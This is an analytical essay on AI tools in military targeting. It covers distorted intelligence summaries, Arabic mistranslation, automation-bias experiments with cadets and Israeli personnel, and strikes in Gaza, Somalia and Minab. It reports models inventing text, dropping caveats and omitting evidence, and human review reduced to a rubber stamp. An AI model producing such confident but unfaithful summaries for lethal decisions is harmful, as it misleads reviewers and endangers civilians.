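The faithfulness tests would miss this failure. "Three reports describe missiles at the compound" is faithful if three reports say so, but it misleads a reader who assumes that three people saw missiles.

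### Answers that follow the question

An analyst who asks only for evidence that the compound stores missiles may get an accurate summary that leaves out the rent contract and the fishing nets. If the analyst had asked "What is this compound used for?", the summary would probably have included them.

A February 2026 Princeton paper, quoted by Defense One, found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as evidence selected to confirm their beliefs would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The analyst at least knows what the question was, but an approving commander who receives only the answer may think a search for missiles was a survey of the compound. This is a good reason to keep the question attached to the summary.

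### Translation

Translation usually comes before summary, so its errors carry into everything that follows. *Large Language Models Hallucination* notes that a model can produce a grammatical translation with a new or irrelevant meaning, particularly when the original is ambiguous or the language has little training data. An English reader can't detect such an error from the translation's fluency. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which summaries were less faithful for complex content, and less faithful still when they were written in a different language from the source.

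There are many ways to mistranslate Arabic. Its everyday writing omits short vowels, so "he killed" and "he was killed" look the same in a text message, and only context distinguishes them. Dialects also differ in vocabulary. *Al-afiya* means good health in much of the Middle East, where people wish it to one another as a courtesy, but in Morocco it means fire. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warned against using software optimized for one Arabic dialect to gauge opinion across the whole region.

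Translators can spell one Arabic name several ways in Latin letters, which may make one man look like several. Thousands of men share a nickname such as Abu Ali, and a summary can treat different men who use it as one person. A literal translation of coded speech can be accurate but miss what the speaker meant. If militants call an attack a wedding, a model that doesn't know the code will miss the attack, and a model that does know it may mistake talk of a real wedding for talk of an attack.

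Israel's processing of Arabic intercepts is the best-documented military case. Its forces collect too much data to clean by hand, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), describes how the military transcribes and translates calls, texts and audio messages on Microsoft's Azure platform. Company data showed heavy use of translation tools and OpenAI models, but not which models. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its product for transcribing and translating speech, can make up text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric.

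An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a machine translation had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first, but the officer, who was there by chance, caught the mistake. Otherwise, people who had been talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

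The machine had to output one meaning, and nothing in its output showed that another was possible. Showing both meanings would have alerted even a reviewer who knew no Arabic to the ambiguity. The military said an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. In this case, a human check was in place and nearly failed. If the person checking read the translation first, it may have influenced how they heard the original, though the officer's account isn't enough to establish this.

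In another case, the same officer found a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza, and the system had misidentified them as potential militants. Those files contained no other incriminating evidence. The translation of the title may have been correct, but it lacked the context that makes "finals" harmless.

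Both cases come from one anonymous officer who caught the errors, so they can't show how often such errors go unnoticed. The system attaches a call's time, names and phone numbers to a person's profile, but an officer who wants to check the call must take an extra step to hear the audio or see the translated transcript.

### Three source reports and one paragraph

In an invented file on the compound near the port, an analyst has these three source reports:

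- **May 3, informant of untested reliability.** A driver who delivers to the port says his cousin saw long crates, possibly missiles, go into the north shed one night in April. The driver saw nothing himself.
- **May 9, allied intelligence service.** A port driver reports a missile delivery to the walled compound in April.
- **Four years earlier, note from the city registry.** The navy has given up the north shed. A boatbuilder rents it, and six apprentices sleep in the loft.

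The allied service had questioned the same driver, though its report doesn't mention this. The analyst asks a model to summarize the evidence that the compound stores anti-ship missiles, and gets this paragraph:

"Multiple sources confirm that the navy stores anti-ship missiles at the compound. Deliveries go to the north shed at night. There are no reports of civilians on the site."

| Words in the summary | What the source reports contain | Loss | Error it invites |
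|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple sources" | One driver, repeating his cousin | One origin presented as corroboration | Commission: approving because the sources agree |
| "confirm" | "Possibly missiles", secondhand | Dropped caveat | Commission: treating a rumor as a finding |
| "the navy stores" | The navy gave up the shed | Invented content | Commission: accepting a civilian building as a military one |
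| "anti-ship" | Nothing; the word comes from the question | Framing | Commission: overrating the target's importance |
| "Deliveries go" | One delivery, in April | Over-general claim, lost date | Commission: striking missiles that may have left |
| "no reports of civilians" | Six apprentices in the loft | Invented content | Commission: accepting a low civilian casualty estimate |
| No mention | A boatbuilder rents the shed | Omitted source report | Omission: never asking who uses the shed |

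The omission in the last row is the most damaging, because the missing note gives another explanation for the crates, since boatbuilders also receive long ones. People can miss a note even when no language model is involved, as apparently happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

A program that compared each sentence of the summary with the source reports might flag "anti-ship" and the claim about civilians. It could well pass "multiple sources", since there are two documents. It would not flag the omission of the boatbuilder, because it checks only sentences that are in the summary.

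The old note doesn't prove that the compound is harmless. Four years is long enough for a boatbuilder to leave and a navy to return. The right response is to get a new photograph, and a better summary would have led the reviewer to ask for one:

"One driver, repeating what his cousin told him, reports that long crates, possibly holding missiles, entered the north shed in April. An allied report may rely on the same driver. A four-year-old note records that a boatbuilder rented the shed and apprentices slept there. No newer report covers who uses the shed."

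This version is 17 words longer. Nobody would need a summary of only three reports, but in a folder of 300, the registry note is one old document among many, and a model with a strict length limit may well leave it out.

### Standards for wording uncertainty

American intelligence agencies have a rule against most of these losses. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainties, separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. It also assigns a probability range to each term analysts may use to express likelihood.

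| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event, and the directive forbids stating the two in the same sentence. An analyst might write that the shed probably holds missiles, then add that confidence is low because the only source is secondhand. A commander who sees only "probably" can't tell this judgment from one based on ten good photographs.

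On the directive's scale, a model that changes "likely" to "very likely" raises the stated probability from 55–80 percent to 80–95 percent. In Du's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized firm denials almost perfectly but had the most trouble telling "probable" from "possible". "Possible" isn't on the directive's list, so converting an informant's "possibly missiles" into an approved term requires deciding how probable it is. If a model does this without saying so, its analytic judgment looks like a stylistic edit.

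The approved vocabulary can also lend false authority, because a model can write "we assess with high confidence" when no one has assessed anything. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence, in which every claim is traceable, confidence is calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible and an analyst checks for errors. None of the papers it covers demonstrated a language model system that fully met this standard. The directive governs the analysis that intelligence agencies produce, so a paragraph that a staff officer gets from a chatbot in an operations center may never reach anyone whose job is to apply the directive.

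### Human analysts make these mistakes too

Officers summarized intelligence badly before language models existed, so models should be compared with people doing the same job. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those experts had written of the same 100 medical articles for a journal read by physicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Claude, the most careful model in their other tests, was not part of this comparison.

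Other comparisons favor the models. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites studies in which even open models did better than the reference summaries in standard collections, which people often rate poorly for relevance and consistency. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier research on clinical text in which readers preferred the best adapted models' summaries to human ones for completeness and correctness. The result seems to depend heavily on whose summaries researchers compare with the models'. An analyst who has followed one port for six years probably resembles the medical experts, but a staff officer summarizing an unfamiliar file at three in the morning may not.

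People also drop caveats and change details when they retell something, just as the models do. Speaking from memory on Democracy Now! in August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that in the payment case a language model had mistaken "payment" for "payload" and people had been added to a target list. The AP had reported that a machine of unspecified type confused "payment" with a launcher grip, and that people could have been added.

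There are far too few linguists, so without machine translation most intercepts would go unread, including some that would clear a suspect. A rough translation that is often wrong is still useful if it sends an Arabic speaker to the right recording, but it is dangerous if a reviewer relies on it instead of the recording.

Human mistakes tend to differ from one analyst to the next, whereas a model that misreads a word in a certain dialect is likely to misread it in every intercepted call where it appears. Such an error is easier to fix once somebody finds it, but until then it can put the same false claim in hundreds of files, where the repetition can look like independent confirmation. An analyst can explain why their summary leaves someone out. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it generates that reason afterward, and it may not describe how the model produced the summary.

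## Experiments on targeting decisions by soldiers and civilians

Only a few researchers have given soldiers a machine's advice about a target and recorded how they responded. Most of them report that soldiers follow such advice too little rather than too much. If so, the medical results are a poor guide to targeting, and the fear that officers will approve strikes without scrutiny is at least partly misplaced. But the evidence is weaker than it first looks, mainly because of how the researchers defined and counted cases of following advice too much or too little.

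### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

For the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right.

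Participants then completed ten real rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each picture, in which something partly or completely hid the telltale features. After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training. They also varied at random whether the recommendation was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their first answer.

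Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

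The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The measure of switching also counts corrected mistakes the same as new ones, so a switch isn't necessarily an error. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are a better sign that knowledge helps. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer on the AI's advice, those who knew least about AI switched to the right answer about half the time, and those who knew most did so nearly 70 percent of the time.

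Participants who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on the advice of a well-tested AI more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. When the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, participants switched about 24 percent of the time regardless of skill. The best performers therefore gave slightly less weight to the AI than to the analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, participants in general preferred the AI. Neither result suggests a broad prejudice for or against AI.

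The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone that close to guessing has good reason to take advice from nearly any source. An experienced analyst has more to lose by deferring, so the public's behavior may be a poor guide to the analyst's. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that people who identify aircraft for a living would not judge this task differently, and they later tested that assumption.

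### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 students from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the task for a little extra credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the five easier rounds because a hidden feature in the harder rounds made the advice impossible to check.

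The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that algorithm aversion is a much more common mistake than automation bias in both groups.

These percentages have the wrong denominator. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it, and the researchers' total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the researchers' total is 1,592. The totals evidently include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Because the researchers randomized whether the advice was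 right, it was wrong in about half of these rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Counted as automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same count as a share of rounds with wrong advice, if these were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
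| The same count as a share of rounds with right advice, if these were half | 89% | 90% |

The adjusted estimates come from a regression that the researchers restricted to cases where the advice was wrong, controlling for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets still followed wrong advice much less often than the civilians, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians) don't overlap. But both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

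Even the adjusted figures may be too low, because participants who had already picked the wrong answer had no need to switch when the AI recommended it. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in about 10 percent of the rounds where they could have, and the public in about 35 percent. Time pressure probably made the first answers less accurate than in practice, so these figures are rough. The public's rate happens to match the one Chanda and colleagues found among physicians in dermatology.

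A more serious problem is that the aversion figures probably count many people who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. Correct advice can change an answer only if the initial answer was wrong. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If they had been guessing, they would have started out wrong in about 129 of these, but the aversion count is 229. At least 100 of the counted rejections therefore probably came from cadets who already agreed with the AI. By the same reasoning, at least 320 of the public's 718 probably came from people who already agreed with it. This would also explain why the two groups have nearly identical aversion rates despite differing so much in other ways.

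It is uncertain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the reason is military education and training in AI, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their regression, neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds made a significant difference after accounting for West Point attendance. The regression tested for a straight-line effect of AI knowledge, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The public sample also came from nine countries, which the regression didn't adjust for, and was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets. Careful people may also be more likely to apply to West Point, in which case the difference may not be due to what they learn there. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 27 points.

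Cadets responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested, while the description made little difference in the public sample. The cadet percentages are doubtful because a summary table in the same paper has cadets switching in 14 percent of rounds overall. If the difference is real, the researchers are right that it's sensible to listen more to a tested system. But the cadets had only the description to judge by, and the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A headquarters that described a poor tool the same way could expect the same deference.

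### Stubbornness and distrust

A better count would still leave a problem with the claim that aversion outweighs automation bias. Suppose a participant can't tell good advice from bad and defers to the adviser in a share s of disagreements. That participant follows wrong advice at the rate s and rejects right advice at the rate 1 − s. If s is 20 percent, they score 20 percent for automation bias and 80 percent for aversion, whatever they think of machines. Anyone who usually keeps their own answer will likewise score higher for aversion. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

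The procedure encouraged participants to keep their initial answer. They gave it before seeing the advice, and the screen that asked for a final decision reminded them of it. A reviewer normally reads the target nomination first and has no earlier answer to defend.

The aversion to machines disappears when the AI is compared with a human adviser, which is a fairer test. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds on an AI's advice and 6.1 percent on a human's. The matched public sample switched in 12.1 and 11.1 percent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

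It's also doubtful that ignoring this adviser was a mistake, because the AI was right only about half the time. A cadet who was right in 77 percent of practice rounds would probably have done best to ignore it altogether. The cadets couldn't know that, and the AI was described as extensively tested, which implies better accuracy than chance, so some of them may have ignored it for bad reasons. Still, an experiment with such an unreliable AI is a poor test of whether people trust AI too little.

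### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The best evidence for aversion comes from Israel, whose forces have used targeting software in war. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross reconstructed the interface of a real decision-support system for the experiments. They planned to have participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

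In *AI for Military Support*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract, which reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information about the target removed the difference. A commenter on Schneier's post describes this detail as three points of source data. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

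This result is stronger than the aversion count from West Point because the participants were military personnel deciding about strikes in a scenario with civilian lives at stake, and the comparison with human officers isolates their reaction to the machine. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting so often, and with so little data, that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom. His concern is reasonable, although he also calls the experiments a single study with clear limitations.

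However, the comparison can't show how often people approve a bad strike. Suppose a nomination names the wrong building, and 60 percent of officers approve it when a colleague proposes it and 50 percent when software does. The officers trust the software less, but half of them still approve the strike it proposes. Automation bias can therefore exist alongside a preference for people, and to detect it, researchers have to vary whether the machine is right, as Horowitz and Kahn did. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how participants handled wrong nominations or how large the gap in approvals was.

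Some of the extra caution may also have been reasonable. The more civilians a strike would put at risk, the more a reviewer should want to know about the evidence, and a reviewer can ask an intelligence officer how she arrived at the number of people in a building. If the replica did not explain this, participants had less information for judging its proposals. The second experiment fits this reading, since the gap closed once participants had more information. That information helped if it made them more willing to approve sound nominations, but if it made them equally willing to approve unsound ones, it removed a useful hesitation.

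Personal attitudes also mattered. The abstract mentions "individual predispositions", and the commenter on Schneier's post says that wanting revenge against the enemy, being male and being politically conservative predicted approving more strikes. If that account is accurate, strike decisions depend partly on factors unrelated to the software or the evidence.

The findings are hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli personnel approved some of the software's suggestions in Gaza within about 20 seconds. Both could be true, because survey respondents do not have other targets waiting for review.

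Even a real aversion might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates how much faster software is with a hypothetical human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If reviewers approved every target from the human process, they would have to reject more than 99 percent of the system's targets to keep the number of strikes the same. No experiment has found an aversion nearly that strong.

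### Senior officers' opinions and cadets' trigger fingers

More senior officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions of systems whose features vary, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgment. Officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control over it, and when it was subject to oversight, particularly by international bodies. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

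Lushenko thinks these survey results contradict scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that these officers disapprove of uncritical deference. But the survey measured their opinions of systems in general, and people can rely on a system they don't much trust, as Skitka's students apparently did. An officer who insists on human control in a questionnaire might still skip the source reports when there are 40 files to get through. Lushenko also lists excessive trust in AI when deciding whether to kill among the challenges of military AI, citing a 2024 study by Holbrook and colleagues.

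In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions about whether to fire. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each participant played a gunner who was using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. Participants fired by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, and could do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

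The researchers gave some clips correct labels, others wrong labels, and the rest none. The labels resembled those that image-recognition software puts on a video feed. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions, nor did wrong ones significantly worsen them. The object in the stranger's hand had a large effect. If the researchers used a standard logit model, which turns a sum of effects into a probability, their estimates for the sharper footage in one series of clips imply that participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera. By that estimate, they shot most of the people holding cameras, so correct labels could have prevented many errors.

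Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw. The researchers had also told them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. In addition, 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the standard errors in that series, labels could have raised or lowered the share of correct decisions by around ten percentage points without the researchers detecting it.

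The result is consistent with Skitka's later studies, in which automation bias disappeared when the other evidence was as prominent as the computer's output. The Australian cadets could see the stranger the whole time, and the label was only additional information. Their performance with the cameras shows that people who resist a machine's influence can still judge poorly.

### What the experiments leave out

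Participants in these experiments read very little. The aircraft adviser produced one word that mattered, "friendly" or "enemy", and the Australian software produced labels. The Israeli experiments came closest to a real targeting screen, but participants judged only a proposed strike with some supporting data. None of the five studies has published results on a long summary that a language model wrote from source reports the reader hasn't seen. The nearest equivalent is the harder half of the aircraft task, in which a hidden feature prevented participants from checking the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their count of errors for that reason. In the survey of 9,000 adults, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

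The experiments also did not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe such errors, because participants couldn't revise their answers when no advice arrived. The other designs also measured reactions to what the machine or its description contained. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by giving one group of officers the whole file on the compound near the port, and another group a summary that leaves out the note about the boatbuilder. They could then record how many in each group ask who uses the shed. Nobody appears to have done this with officers who approve strikes.

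Both experiments were also too short to tire the participants. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the aircraft task, and the Australians watched about four minutes of video. Participants in both finished well within the roughly half an hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit of vigilance, but reviewers on a night shift in the second week of a war would have to work past that limit.

Short sessions also prevent people from forming habits. Participants in the aircraft task received advice about nine times, and the practice rounds showed them how good their own judgment was but not how good the adviser's was. An adviser that is right half the time can't lead people to check less, as an accurate one can. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who followed wrong suggestions much more readily, had first seen ten correct ones in a row. Long use could also reduce trust, since Horowitz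 and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted even a highly reliable system after seeing it fail. Whether trust rises or falls probably depends on whether users find out about the failures, and after a strike they often don't.

The participants did not have to justify rejecting the AI's advice to a superior who was waiting for a target list. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms that govern how their subordinates adopt AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams to find out what happens when procedures call for trusting the software. Pressure from superiors could make people either more or less willing to accept the AI's advice. A commander who has just had to answer for civilian deaths may make everyone more cautious for a while. But officers who privately distrust a system and approve its nominations anyway, because rejecting them causes trouble, would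 appear averse to AI in every survey described here, even though strike records would show that they complied with it.

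## What is known from strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Strike records could show how often reviewers accept software output, but armed forces seldom release them. Outsiders know about the strikes in Gaza mostly from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously, and about those in Somalia mostly from counts of the dead. They have more evidence about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, including satellite images, a United Nations inquiry and leaks from an American inquiry.

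Critics have blamed AI for civilian deaths in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. Automation bias may have played a part, but people also kill civilians because a record is wrong, because their rules allow it or because they are in a hurry. Separating these causes requires asking what the same people would have done without AI.

### Gaza

The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 it described the system on its website as a way to produce recommendations quickly for intelligence researchers. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the fighting of 2021 the machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them.

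Lavender, which scores people, is much less well documented. Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. Commanders then approved the list for general use.

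One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his sister, but not if it had passed to his brother or if the software had misjudged a man. Spending 20 minutes on this check instead of the widely cited 20 seconds would have caught hardly any more of these errors, because the officers were checking only whether the target was male.

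The officers said the army did not require them to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. If so, they were following orders when they relied on Lavender. Some may also have trusted the software too much, but their behavior can't show this, because officers who distrusted it and still followed the procedure would have approved the same names.

Commanders also decided how high a score made someone a target. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to list police officers and civil defense workers. On this view, many results that people attribute to the machine reflected commanders' thresholds.

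Other rules determined how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Under such a rule, 100 strikes on correctly identified militants could kill 2,000 civilians.

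The software still mattered because it made a permissive policy practical. According to Abraham's sources, before the war the army marked only senior militants for attack in their homes, and each case took a lot of work. No staff could have built files on tens of thousands of junior militants by hand.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. According to The Guardian, he described using machine learning to find unknown militants who resembled known ones, and said that people made the decisions.

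The statement about independent examination describes a rule, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if checking the target's sex counted as the examination. But accounts from six anonymous officers can't establish how common 20-second approvals were, and the military has released no logs that would.

Lavender produces a score, so these accounts don't show how officers respond to a written summary.

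### Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (November 2026) looked for the effect of targeting software in records of civilian harm. He wrote the analysis for Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, and The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Citing Katrina Manson's reporting, Shabibi dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle, an air base used by US special forces, to December 2017. He reports that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and he finds no evidence for its advocates' claim that it made targeting more accurate.

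The lack of visible improvement is fair evidence against those advocates' claims. The rise in harm is weaker evidence about the software, because President Trump had loosened Obama-era limits on strikes a few months earlier, when he declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. That 80 percent increase would raise civilian deaths by 80 percent even if each strike were no more dangerous than before.

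Reporting of civilian deaths also changed. Africa Command first admitted killing civilians in Somalia in April 2019, after Amnesty International had investigated several strikes, and began publishing regular casualty reports only in 2020. More attention from researchers and journalists probably brought more deaths to light. Somalia may also have been an unusual place to test the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

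A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not. But the military classifies that information and may not have it. When Airwars asked about a man killed in February 2024, on a night when US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

The early Maven was also an image-recognition tool with no language model. Shabibi describes its use in Syria in 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat later told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

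Maven correctly detected a vehicle. That detection alone didn't support the judgment that the passengers were a threat, and Shabibi attributes the decision to attack to the commander. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. That makes Maven a cause of the strike, but it doesn't show that anyone trusted it too much.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to come for their children, according to an AP reconstruction. One father collected his son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

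Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Other counts differ.

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission, in September | At least 156 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as AP reports | 168 | Most |
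| Iranian officials, as The New York Times reported in March | At least 175 | Most |

The prosecutor's figure includes an unborn child and replaced the earlier official total of 168. Some reports treat 168 as the number of children alone. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults. The named counts deserve more weight because relatives, forensic staff or outside researchers could check them.

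The UN mission, a panel of three independent experts, interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school was "the intended point of impact". The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighboring naval base. It found that two missiles hit the school, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was using in the war.

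If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missiles worked as intended and the mistake was in choosing the building. The preliminary American inquiry found the same, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times in March.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran and still said in the summer that he didn't think "it was us". The White House and the State Department dismissed the UN report, which is not legally binding, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

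### The database entry and the 2019 note

The school building once belonged to the base, which the Revolutionary Guard's navy uses. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

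Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the building a military target. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which had focused more on the country's missiles and on China and North Korea.

One analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool not connected to the official target database, so the commanders never saw it, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the entry. An American official similarly told AP that the discovery had not spread sufficiently among the agencies and military staffs. The people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

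The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the system. This part of the failure is older than Maven's language models and would have existed without them.

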